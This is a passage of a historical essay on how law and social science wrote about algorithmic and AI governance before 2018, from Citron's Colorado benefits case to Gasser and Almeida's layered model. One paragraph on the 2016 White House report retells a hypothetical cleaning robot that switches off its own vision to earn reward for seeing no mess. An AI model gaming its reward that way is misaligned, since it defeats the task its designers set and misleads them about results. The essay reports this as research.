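# "AI governance" in law and the social sciences before 2018

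## How law and social science wrote about algorithms and governance up to 2017

By 2018, lawyers, internet-policy scholars and sociologists had spent about twenty years writing about how software governs people and how societies might govern it, and some had already discussed AI by name. Many accounts nevertheless trace the term "AI governance" to a research agenda that the political scientist Allan Dafoe published that year.

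In this older literature, governance covers all the ways public and private bodies steer conduct, through not only law but also standards, social norms, markets and the technical design of products. Regulation is narrower and means deliberately steering behaviour by setting a standard, monitoring compliance and correcting departures. State law is one form of regulation, but a trade association also regulates when it audits its members against a code of conduct. Much of the writing comes from science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how technologies and societies shape each other. STS scholars treat a device as one part of a larger arrangement of people, rules and equipment, and ask who benefits from its design.

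Authors did not always define these words. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI policy, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022) report that policy documents on AI hardly ever define "governance" and that researchers often don't either. Two writers who use the word may therefore mean very different things by it.

### Software design as a rule

In *Lex Informatica* (1998), the law professor Joel Reidenberg argued that engineers make rules for computer networks, alongside legislatures and agencies. Engineers do this when they choose a standard, a configuration or a default. For example, a browser that accepts tracking cookies unless the user objects sets a policy on personal data for everyone who never changes the settings. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to recognise such choices as a body of rules and to use them.

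*Algocracy as Hypernudging*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compares two ways a state can try to stop drunk driving. It can set a legal limit for blood alcohol, test drivers and punish those who exceed it. It can also require an interlock in every car, which keeps the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. A driver can break the law and take the consequences, but the interlock removes that choice. It also cannot make exceptions, as a judge can for someone who was rushing a dying passenger to hospital.

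Lawrence Lessig, another American law professor, made the idea famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). The book treats the architecture of software as one of four forces that constrain what people do, along with law, social norms and markets. Grimmelmann (2005) names Reidenberg as the most important forerunner and draws the political conclusion that decisions about the internet's technical future are decisions about social policy, because they will have the force of law without looking much like law.

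Later lawyers took different warnings from this. For Kaminski (2023), technology is a regulatory force that non-lawyers create in non-legal institutions, so anyone drafting rules for it has to understand those people and institutions. Tien worried more about governments themselves regulating through technology, because norms such as privacy grow out of people's experience of a new technology and their arguments about it, and a state that builds its own preference into the architecture can distort that growth.

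### Colorado's benefits software

Danielle Citron, then at the University of Maryland, extended the idea from the internet to welfare agencies. Under American administrative law, an agency that decides one person's case owes that person notice and a hearing, while an agency that makes a general rule must usually publish a proposal and take comments. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems decide cases and make rules at the same time without providing either protection. Her fullest example came from Colorado.

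The Colorado Benefits Management System began operating statewide in September 2004, after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties. It handled applications for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and welfare payments. State programmers translated the law into "decision tables", and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them to each applicant's facts. By April 2007 the programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the tables. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. Another turned down pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Others stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law, and left telephone bills out of household expenses. The system also wrongly gave food stamps to college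 students who worked less than the required twenty hours a week.

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.93 per cent before the launch to 7.42 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48 per cent. The state auditor found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food stamp applications and in 41 per cent of a sample of Medicaid cases. The federal government sought more than ten million dollars from Colorado for overpaid food stamps. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to get round the faults, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. A newspaper reported the problem affecting cancer patients in May 2005, and the programmers corrected the rule in March 2007.

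Citron asked Colorado for the decision tables but received only the notes on fixes, so the figure of nine hundred counts repairs and leaves out any wrong rule that nobody had noticed. She grants that Colorado was a worst case but adds that a less dramatic failure might be more dangerous, because its illegal rules could stay hidden.

Citron argued that parts of the law were lost when programmers translated it into code. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Someone who then loses benefits cannot tell whether a clerk entered a wrong fact or the program contains a wrong rule, and a hearing officer cannot tell either, because the Colorado system kept no record of the rules it had applied. Eligibility workers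 in Colorado, California and Texas checked and finalised the computer's decisions, but all three systems still produced many errors. Citron thought the workers missed these errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it.

To restore notice and hearings, Citron proposed that every system keep an audit trail of the facts and the actual rules behind each small decision. She wanted agencies to train hearing officers to expect computer error and to require them to explain in writing how far they relied on the computer. She also wanted courts to change how they apply *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 Supreme Court case under which they weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit. Citron thought courts should count the benefit to later cases. Paying an expert to examine a benefits program can seem too expensive for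 one child's hearing, but if the expert finds a faulty rule, the state pays once and thousands of later cases are decided correctly.

For the rules themselves, Citron wanted vendors to publish their source code and agencies to test the software on hypothetical cases designed by independent policy experts, both before launch and whenever policy changed. Review boards would let the public comment on design and testing. She also argued that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion. A statute saying that an official "may" do something is a sign of such a decision. She suggested that software could still list the factors an official should weigh and require reasons for the result, in answer to the possible objection that discretion only replaces the programmer's distortions with the official's prejudices.

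Colorado kept the system. In 2008 the state repaid the Department of Agriculture 9.4 million dollars for errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), which also describes county workers going through as many as 80 screens for one moderately complex application. *Reform the CBMS* (2025) is by the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an interested party that brought a class action over the early errors. It describes a client who lost coverage while the current contractor, Deloitte, took months to correct a fault, and says that the state's oversight of the contract is very limited. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), by Citron and the law professor Ryan Calo, says that programmers had put wrong rules into benefits systems mostly by mistake or inattention.

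### Governance by algorithms and governance of algorithms

Colorado used software to sort claimants but could not control that software properly. Scholars came to treat these as separate issues. They distinguished governance by algorithms, which is the use of software to sort, steer or decide about people, from governance of algorithms, which means the rules and institutions that hold such software, and those who run it, to account.

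In *Governance of algorithms*, Saurwein, Just and Latzer (2015) turned from the influence of algorithms to how it could be controlled. The three communication scholars at the University of Zurich studied "algorithmic selection", in which software picks out pieces of information and assigns them relevance, as search engines, spam filters, credit scores and trading programs do. A companion article, *Governance by Algorithms* (Just and Latzer, 2016), dealt with the influence itself.

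The 2015 article begins from nine risks:

- manipulation
- bias and shrinking variety
- censorship
- surveillance and loss of privacy
- social discrimination
- breach of intellectual property rights
- abuse of market power
- effects on the human brain and its capacities
- loss of human control over technology

It sets five modes of governance against these. The modes range from the market, where consumers switch services and firms offer safer ones, to command and control by the state. Between these two are self-organisation by a single company, self-regulation by a whole industry, and co-regulation, in which industry and state share the work.

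Saurwein and colleagues then collected the measures adopted or proposed for each risk and placed them on the line. They found measures of every kind for privacy, while bias had been left almost entirely to the market. They found no measures for loss of human control, and remarked that regulators had little experience with risks such as "uncontrollability", giving artificial intelligence as their example. So a media-policy table from 2015 already included the concern that would later occupy the AI safety community, the researchers and funders who concentrate on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

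Each mode has its own weakness. Consumers cannot avoid a bias they cannot see. A company that discloses its ranking method helps people who want to game or copy it. A data broker that sells only to other businesses has much less of a public reputation to protect than Amazon does. A state that orders a search engine to be "objective" may lack both the legitimacy and the means to enforce the order. Saurwein and colleagues concluded that no single solution fits every case and recommended choosing a mix of measures for each risk. They recorded where measures existed or had been suggested, but did not show that any of them worked.

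STS scholars raised more basic questions. In *Governing Algorithms*, a "provocation piece", Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013) asked what algorithms actually do. At a conference of the same name at New York University in May 2013, a participant asked what an algorithm actually is. Ziewitz (2016) recounts this in *Governing Algorithms*, the introduction to a special issue that grew out of the conference.

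Ziewitz observed that writing about algorithms tends to follow a drama in two acts. Algorithms first appear as powerful actors that rule over news, credit and welfare. They then turn out to be impossible to understand, which makes them seem even more powerful. But historians and ethnographers who looked closely at credit scoring or at the bots that patrol Wikipedia found data, databases, engineers and institutions, and no separate thing called "the algorithm" to which they could attribute the consequences. Ziewitz proposed keeping the word, because the public debate depends on it, but treating it as a prompt for inquiry.

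This matters for regulation because regulators need someone to direct their rules at. In *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017), Leighton Andrews recalled working at the BBC about twenty years earlier on rules for the set-top boxes that decided which television channels a household could watch. The boxes ran on simple algorithms, Andrews wrote, but the rules were aimed at the companies' conduct.

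### Yeung's eight forms and a research agenda from 2017

That collection came out of a workshop that the London School of Economics and King's College London held in July 2017. In its opening paper, Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken wrote about regulation "of and by" algorithms. They asked whether algorithmic regulation was new, given that every system of regulation sets standards, gathers information and changes behaviour. Part of their answer was that some algorithms update themselves in ways that even their original programmers may not be able to follow.

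Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at King's and one of the organisers, used the same three stages to sort the systems into types. At each stage, a designer chooses between two settings. Her article, *Algorithmic Regulation: A Critical Interrogation*, went online in 2017 and appeared in *Regulation & Governance* in 2018.

| Stage | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Fixed | Adaptive: the system revises it |
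| Gathering information | Data on past conduct | Predictions inferred from data |
| Changing behaviour | The system acts automatically | The system recommends, and a person decides |

Two settings at each of three stages give eight forms. A network of speed cameras that issues its own fines applies a fixed limit, records what a driver has done, and imposes the penalty automatically. A predictive policing program can differ at all three stages. It revises what counts as a suspicious pattern as new data arrive, forecasts where crime will happen, and suggests a patrol that a commander may or may not send. A driver can challenge the camera's reading, but a resident of the patrolled street has much less to challenge, because the standard keeps changing and the predicted crime hasn't happened yet.

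Of the three distinctions, the one between acting and recommending looks the weakest. Colorado's software counts as recommending because caseworkers finalised its decisions, but if Citron is right about automation bias, their approval changed little. The scheme classifies systems by how they are set up, and the way staff use them can erase the difference. The concept of algorithmic regulation lasted nonetheless. Looking back in 2021, Yeung and Lena Ulbricht presented it as a mode of social coordination and control and noted how far public debate had shifted in five years.

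In the same year as Yeung's article, John Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, and thirteen co-authors published *Algorithmic Governance: Developing a Research Agenda Through the Power of Collective Intelligence*. They held a workshop for scholars from several disciplines using "interactive management", a structured method for drawing ideas out of a group and ordering them. Participants considered the barriers to algorithmic governance that is both effective and legitimate, and then which research methods could address particular barriers. A system was effective if it achieved a proper policy goal, and legitimate if its procedure was fair, open and unbiased. A system can be one without the other, such as an accurate fraud detector whose decisions nobody can appeal.

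The main result was a framework that linked barriers with research methods. It records the participants' considered judgement and cannot be used to estimate how common or serious each barrier is. For the history of the term, the fact that a group of academics published a research agenda on algorithmic governance matters as much as what the agenda contained, because it appeared a year before Dafoe's agenda on AI governance.

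Gritsenko (2020), in *Algorithmic governance*, credits sociology, science and technology studies, media studies and socio-legal research with scrutinizing algorithmic governance, and describes political science's contribution as limited.

### From algorithms to AI

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer wrote about AI by name. He starts from features that make AI hard to regulate in advance. Developers need little visible infrastructure, may work in many places, and can assemble a system from parts that others made separately. Outsiders may be unable to see how the resulting system works. Courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm.

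Scherer therefore proposed a statute that would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency could not ban uncertified systems, but certification would reduce companies' liability for injuries. If a certified system hurt someone, its designers, makers and sellers would face limited liability, and the victim would generally have to prove negligence. If the system was uncertified, the companies that sold it would face strict liability, so the victim would not have to prove fault and could recover the full damages from any one of them.

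The main objection is that AI is not one kind of product. The agency would have to define AI before it could certify anything, and Scherer conceded that experts had no accepted definition. Later policy documents did not supply one. Ulnicane and colleagues found that they used "AI" as an umbrella term for machine learning, algorithms and autonomous systems. A single agency would also have to judge medical software, cars and trading programs, whose dangers have little in common. By contrast, the state measures that Saurwein and colleagues surveyed dealt with particular risks rather than with a technology as such. Scherer's scheme partly answers the objection by letting the agency write and revise the definition. It deals less well with systems that update themselves, a problem Lodge and Mennicken raised, because a certificate covers only the version that the agency tested.

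Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017) set out questions for policymakers under five headings: justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of labour. It also covered problems that cut across these headings, such as how governments should acquire expertise and what they should buy. Calo closed by arguing against organising policy around the fear of a superintelligent machine. He saw no convincing path to one at the time and thought the subject drew attention away from nearer harms.

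Calo chose the word "policy" over "ethics" and "governance". He argued that people disagree about what ethics requires and that no one can enforce it against a company that falls short. He granted that "governance" was flexible, but perhaps so flexible that a reader could not tell who was governing what. His larger objection was that much of the literature on governance assumes that authority will or should pass from the state to other bodies, as it had with the technical organisations that run the internet. He feared that using the word would tacitly shift responsibility for AI to industry. "Policy" left open whether new laws were necessary, but it implied that public authorities would make the final decision, even if companies lobbied them.

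## Official reports, funders and ethics guidelines take up AI, 2016 and 2017

Calo had encountered the choice between "policy" and "governance" the year before, when he helped organise the White House's first public workshop on AI, held in Seattle on 24 May 2016. The White House announced the topic as "Legal and Governance Implications of Artificial Intelligence", according to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016). The hosts at the University of Washington used "Law and Policy", the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from the Tech Policy Lab, which Calo co-directed. By October the government was listing the workshop as "AI, Law, and Governance", with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Economic Council and the University of Washington as co-hosts.

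The speakers used the word broadly. *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016), in MIT Technology Review, reported that Ed Felten, the White House deputy chief technology officer, told the audience that the government was nowhere near regulating AI broadly. Calo wanted the government to influence AI in other ways, such as by coordinating agencies and using its power as a buyer. Several academics proposed that anyone who collects large amounts of data and uses AI should owe legal duties of good faith, as a fiduciary does. Bryant Walker Smith, of the University of South Carolina, wanted each maker of driverless cars to argue publicly that its vehicles were safe, and then to monitor them for as long as they were in use.

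### The White House report

Four more workshops followed, and 161 people and organisations answered a public request for comments. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, used the results in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published on 12 October. Most commenters advised against broad regulation of AI and wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, such as those on vehicle safety. The council largely agreed. Where a regulator already covered a risk, it wanted policymakers to ask first whether the current rules were adequate.

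"Governance" appears in the title of one chapter, "Fairness, Safety, and Governance". The chapter has two parts, one on justice, fairness and accountability and the other on safety and control, and neither is devoted to governance.

The part on fairness continues the older work on automated decisions. One workshop speaker compared a machine that makes public decisions to an administrative agency. Legislatures delegate authority to agencies for their expertise, but also impose due process, oversight and limits on what agencies may decide. Some speakers wanted a similar theory for machines, which is close to what Citron had asked for in 2008. The council also explained how bias can arise even when no programmer is prejudiced, using an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A company trains a model to detect false names, and the model learns that a first name found only once in the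 data is more likely to be false. That rule may work well across the whole population, but a small ethnic group with its own first names will have more names that occur only once, so the model will wrongly reject its members more often.

In the part on safety, the council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and other machine-learning researchers. The paper describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that might switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. Amodei spoke at the workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh.

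The White House report discussed the AI safety community's technical work in the same chapter as racial bias in sentencing. But the council concluded that the community's larger concern, about superintelligent AI, "should have little impact on current policy". It expected general AI, meaning systems at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, to be decades away, though it supported research on longer-term capabilities. It also argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified, because work on present risks to security, privacy and safety would build the capacity to handle later ones. This argument is reasonable for measures such as safety testing, which help in both cases. It is weaker for measures that make sense only for very capable systems, such as the controls on self-improving AI demanded at a conference in California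 three months later.

### A fund with "governance" in its name

On 10 January 2017 a group of donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, each gave $10 million, according to Omidyar Network (2017). The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta each gave $1 million. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society were its "anchor institutions". The money was for applying the humanities and social sciences to AI. Harvard Law School described the fund's mission as research and education in the public interest.

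The fund later announced its first grants, $7.6 million for nine organisations. The two anchors received $5.9 million of this, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. They also sat on the board that distributed the awards, together with the three largest donors. The work was to begin in three areas:

- media and the quality of information
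- social and criminal justice
- autonomous vehicles

"Global governance of artificial intelligence" and bias against underserved groups appeared as problems common to all three. Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million. AI Now in New York was to study bias, data collection and healthcare. Access Now in Brussels was to work with data protection authorities on guidelines for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that would apply from 2018. ITS Rio and the Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong were to extend the debate to Latin America and Asia. Urs Gasser, who ran the Berkman Klein Center and published a model of AI governance later that year, presented these grants as a way to bring in perspectives from outside Harvard and MIT.

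The fund provided money for people already studying algorithms and the internet, and its name included AI governance a year before Dafoe's agenda. The name did not refer to any theory of governance. The donors' list of possible topics ranged from ethical design to public communication, and the topic closest to governance was a question about what "controls" would minimise AI's harms.

### Five early guidelines

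In the same months, governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups began to publish ethics guidelines, or lists of principles for AI, in growing numbers. These guidelines are a kind of soft law, which sets expectations that no court enforces directly.

IEEE, a large professional body for engineers, released *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), one of the longest of these documents, as a draft for public comment. It had more than a hundred contributors. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, coordinated the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a body of computer scientists, addressed American policymakers in its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). The European Parliament added ethical codes to a request for new law in *Civil Law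 Rules on Robotics* (2017). In Japan, a government panel called the Conference toward AI Network Society published *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017).

| Author and date | Main content | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE, December 2016 | Recommendations from eight committees, on subjects from personal data to weapons and superintelligence | Voluntary technical standards, three of them in development |
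| Future of Life Institute, January 2017 | Principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues | Public signatures |
| ACM US Public Policy Council, January 2017 | Seven principles on bias, redress, explanation and audits | None of its own; regulators should encourage redress |
| European Parliament, February 2017 | Liability for robots, a register, an EU agency and a charter of ethical codes | A request for legislation |
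| Japanese panel, July 2017 | Nine principles for developers, including transparency, safety and controllability | None; the panel wanted non-binding soft law |

The ACM statement deals most directly with the kind of problems found in Colorado's benefits software. It holds institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them, and asks institutions to record models, data and decisions so that someone can audit them if harm is suspected. It mentions neither AI nor governance. Stuart Shapiro, who chaired the council, conceded in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) that following the principles could not guarantee unbiased results.

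The European Parliament went furthest towards binding rules. It started from a gap in liability law. Under the existing directive on defective products, an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But a robot that learns from experience may hurt someone even though it had no defect when it left the factory and no one could have foreseen what it would do. The Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation and to study remedies including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for damage that no policy covered. Manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund might receive limited liability, much as Scherer had proposed for companies that certified their systems. The most contentious option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament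 insisted that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human.

EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained that the resolution did not bind the Commission, which only had to give reasons if it refused. The proposed code of conduct for researchers and designers was voluntary. The Parliament therefore treated ethical codes as an addition to legislation, whereas the Japanese panel offered principles instead. Under the Japanese principle of controllability, developers should test systems in a closed setting, such as a laboratory, before release and consider how people could shut them down.

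### Safety researchers among the authors

Two months after the White House council had set superintelligence aside, IEEE included a section on the "safety and beneficence" of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence in *Ethically Aligned Design*. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the committee responsible for the section, and Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was a member. All three institutes belonged to the AI safety community. Researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge sat on the committee that drafted the general principles.

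The committee's main concern in the chapter was that developers may find it hard to add safety to a capable system late in development. It compared this with the programming language C, whose designers chose a compact way of storing text and so left programs open to a kind of attack that remains common decades later. The committee recommended that research teams build systems that do not resist correction or shutdown. It also wanted organisations to set up review boards and agree in advance which events, such as a system rapidly improving itself, would trigger a special review. Committee members favoured openness about safety research but thought the case for publishing other results was less clear, since very capable systems might matter to world politics.

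The Future of Life Institute held its Asilomar conference in January 2017, the same month as the new fund and the ACM statement. *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reports that participants discussed in small groups which principles they could all accept. All three founders of CSER, the Cambridge centre, spoke or joined panels (CSER, 2017). Only five of the 23 principles in the final list are under "longer-term issues", including one that calls for strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself. Others would have suited the ACM equally well, such as the principle that any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit.

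The IEEE committee quoted a proposal from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, that developers build such systems for everyone's good and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". The last Asilomar principle repeats those words. Funding also linked these groups. Reid Hoffman, who gave $10 million to the Ethics and Governance Fund, was among the roughly 150 people at Asilomar, according to IIIM (2017). One of the fund's first grants went to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence for work on making AI decisions interpretable. The Cambridge centre calls the Leverhulme Centre a sister organisation.

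These overlaps make it hard to assign the early guidelines to two separate communities, but the overlaps are not evidence that the AI safety community already used "AI governance" as its own term. None of the 23 principles contains the word "governance", although the Future of Life Institute now introduces them as an early set of "AI governance principles".

### What the guidelines agreed on, and what "governance" did

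Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 documents for *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). Of these, 88 per cent had appeared after 2016, so the White House report and the first IEEE draft were early examples. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

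Those counts show agreement on wording more than on conduct. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. For example, transparency can mean publishing source code or telling customers that a chatbot is not a person, and a company could tell customers this without considering whether to publish its code.

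In *Framing Governance for a Contested Emerging Technology* (2021), Ulnicane and colleagues studied how 49 policy documents on AI from 2016 to 2018 used the word "governance". They treated governance as a frame, a way of describing a problem that also suggests who should solve it. The documents attributed some of AI's problems to a few large companies that controlled its development and paid too little attention to social needs. They proposed that governments take a more active role by promoting AI, reducing its risks and involving the public more widely.

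The documents mostly used "governance" when calling for the state to do more, which partly answers Calo's fear that the term would quietly shift responsibility to industry. But Ulnicane and colleagues also found that the documents offered little on two familiar difficulties of collaborative governance, capture by powerful interests and participants failing to agree. A government that promotes an industry while also guarding against its risks is especially exposed to capture.

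### The charge that ethics displaced law

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), an article in The Intercept, that capture had already happened. Ochigame distinguished between voluntary principles with no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments without greatly reducing profits, and restrictive regulation that limits or bans some uses. Technology companies could accept either of the first two. Ochigame argued that by paying for research and conferences on "ethical AI", they directed attention towards voluntary principles and technical fixes and away from bans, for example on police use of facial recognition. The Media Lab was an anchor of the Ethics and Governance Fund, so the criticism applied to a central part of the new field.

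Ochigame had seen the work from inside, and the guidelines' weak enforcement fits the account. The claim that legislators would have acted sooner without the guidelines is harder to establish. Several projects in 2017 also supported legal regulation. The European Parliament asked for legislation in the same resolution that proposed voluntary codes, and the fund paid Access Now to help put the GDPR into practice. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied more generally in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that companies' misuse of ethical language is no reason to give up moral argument, which people also need to judge whether a law is good.

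The European Union later provided a partial test. In 2018 the Commission appointed an expert group, which produced ethics guidelines the following year. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained publicly that the group had dropped its "red lines", including bans on autonomous weapons and on scoring citizens by their behaviour, and called the result ethics washing. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans social scoring but does not cover military systems. Its preamble cites the group's seven principles. The guidelines may have delayed binding law in Europe, but they did not prevent it, and they supplied some of its vocabulary. This is weaker evidence about the United States, where Ochigame had worked.

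Soft law continued after the Act and gained new uses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its legal duties. Professional bodies also kept revising their principles. The ACM's American and European policy committees expanded the seven principles of 2017 to nine in 2022, as Clarkson University reported, and urged developers to produce evidence about their systems.

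The EU took longer to act on the Parliament's questions about liability. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A separate directive of 2024 treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect in complex cases. It does not create a legal status for electronic persons, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

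## Gasser and Almeida's layered model, November 2017

The guidelines of 2016 and 2017 barely explained how principles should work alongside technical standards and legislation. Gasser and Almeida (2017) proposed arranging them in three layers: technical at the bottom, ethical in the middle, and social and legal at the top. Their five-page article, *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, appeared in the November/December issue of *IEEE Internet Computing*.

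Urs Gasser, a professor at Harvard Law School, co-led the Ethics and Governance of AI initiative at the Berkman Klein Center, which was an anchor of the fund announced that January. Virgilio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil and a faculty associate of the center, studied large distributed computer systems and internet policy.

### Why they started from the internet

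Gasser and Almeida thought AI would be hard to govern for several reasons. The technology was still developing, and any industry is difficult to regulate in advance. A worldwide system would have to allow for cultural differences and reconcile different national legal systems. Separate rules for algorithms, AI and robots might treat connected problems as unrelated, since a self-driving car contains hardware, software, data and algorithms.

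Gasser and Almeida suggested internet governance as one possible model but did little to defend the choice. It is an attractive model because the internet also crosses borders and no single government runs it. In a later chapter, *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, Gasser gave ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, as an example of the new institutions that the internet had produced. Internet organisations were also taking an interest in AI. The Internet Society (2017) had written in an April policy paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, that all stakeholders needed to take part in debates about AI.

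Gasser and Almeida used Calo's list of policy questions to summarise the issues, but they based their model on internet governance, the field that had helped to make Calo wary of the word "governance".

Gasser and Almeida also distinguished weak AI from strong AI. In their account, weak AI performs a fairly narrow task, such as playing a game, recognising a voice or finding patterns in a CT scan. Strong AI would have genuine intelligence and self-awareness and could apply its intelligence to any problem. They reported that people disputed both whether strong AI was possible and what it might do to society. They argued that weak AI already raised governance issues that deserved attention in the present, and they did not discuss strong AI again in the article.

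That distinction has become less useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. Such systems are too broad to fit the definition of weak AI, but people can worry about them without believing they are self-aware.

### Three structural problems

Writers on AI policy tended to list issues, such as privacy, jobs and the use of force. Gasser and Almeida looked for difficulties common to all such issues, and derived from each difficulty a requirement for any future system of governance.

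Gasser and Almeida began with information asymmetries. Only a few experts understand the techniques, and the systems are often inscrutable, so developers know far more than consumers and policymakers do. Governance therefore has to include ways to improve everybody's understanding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists information asymmetries among the main challenges for policymakers, but stresses that developers keep much of what they know proprietary and often have commercial reasons not to share it. Training more experts would help with the shortage Gasser and Almeida described, but it would not make a company disclose its risk assessments.

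Another difficulty is agreeing on norms. The debate had concentrated on AI's dangers, although AI also offered large benefits, such as helping to meet the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. People need somewhere to weigh the dangers against the benefits and settle trade-offs. Different countries will settle them differently, so Gasser and Almeida also wanted interoperability, the ability of different sets of rules to work together.

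Even where people understand a system and agree on what they want from it, governments may lack suitable means of getting it. Gasser and Almeida called this problem "Government mismatches" in the manuscript in Harvard's repository. Uncertainty and complexity make it hard to design effective, efficient and legitimate measures, and they thought that wider changes in the digital age also limited traditional lawmaking.

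Gasser and Almeida concluded that AI needed a more complex form of governance than command and control by the state. They looked to the governance of the internet, nanotechnology and gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population), and named several theories that might help. One was polycentric governance, a concept from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In a later chapter, Gasser described it as an arrangement with many centres of decision-making, overlapping responsibilities and no single body with ultimate authority. Gasser and Almeida took up modularity, a feature common to many of the theories, without choosing among them. They added that any new system would have to fit existing law, particularly human rights.

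### Layers in computer networks

Modularity is a way of managing a complex system by working out which tasks depend heavily on one another. Designers can then change one group of tasks without analysing the effect on all the others. Layering is a form of modularity that arranges the parts of a system in a hierarchy.

Gasser and Almeida's first example was the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model of the late 1970s, which describes how computers communicate. It has seven layers, from physical signals at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. Each layer uses the services of the one below and provides services to the one above. A telephone company can therefore replace copper wire with optical fibre without anyone having to rewrite an email program, as long as the new line passes data to the layer above in the agreed form.

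They also cited David Clark of MIT, who in 2010 described cyberspace in four layers. From top to bottom, they are the people who take part; the information they store, send and transform; the logical building blocks of services; and the physical foundations. If someone posts a photograph online, the photograph is in the information layer, the software and protocols that carry it are in the logical layer, and the phone and cables are in the physical layer. Clark's model is a more useful pattern for governance than OSI because it includes people and content.

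The OSI layers separate cleanly because engineers specified what passes between them. Gasser and Almeida did not specify what passes between technical standards and ethical principles, or between principles and laws.

### What each layer contains

The model sits between AI applications and society. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) summarise its instruments in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, and the table lists these alongside each layer's purpose.

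| Layer | Purpose | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Social and legal | Create institutions and allocate responsibility for regulating AI | Norms, regulation and legislation |
| Ethical | Assess what any AI system does | Criteria and principles |
| Technical | Govern the algorithms and data that systems rely on | Data governance, accountability of algorithms, standards |

The technical layer is the foundation, since commercial robots and medical diagnosis programs both depend on algorithms and data. Gasser and Almeida took five principles for algorithms from a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. They wanted the collection, use and management of data to promote fairness and guard against discrimination based on race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics.

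The ethical layer covers high-level concerns that apply to every type of AI. Gasser and Almeida named human rights as an important source of principles and cited the IEEE's general principles as a new example.

In the social and legal layer, societies set up institutions, such as the certifying agency that Scherer had proposed. Lawmakers can start with the principles and criteria that emerge from the two lower layers and combine them with existing national and international law.

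### Standards first, legislation later

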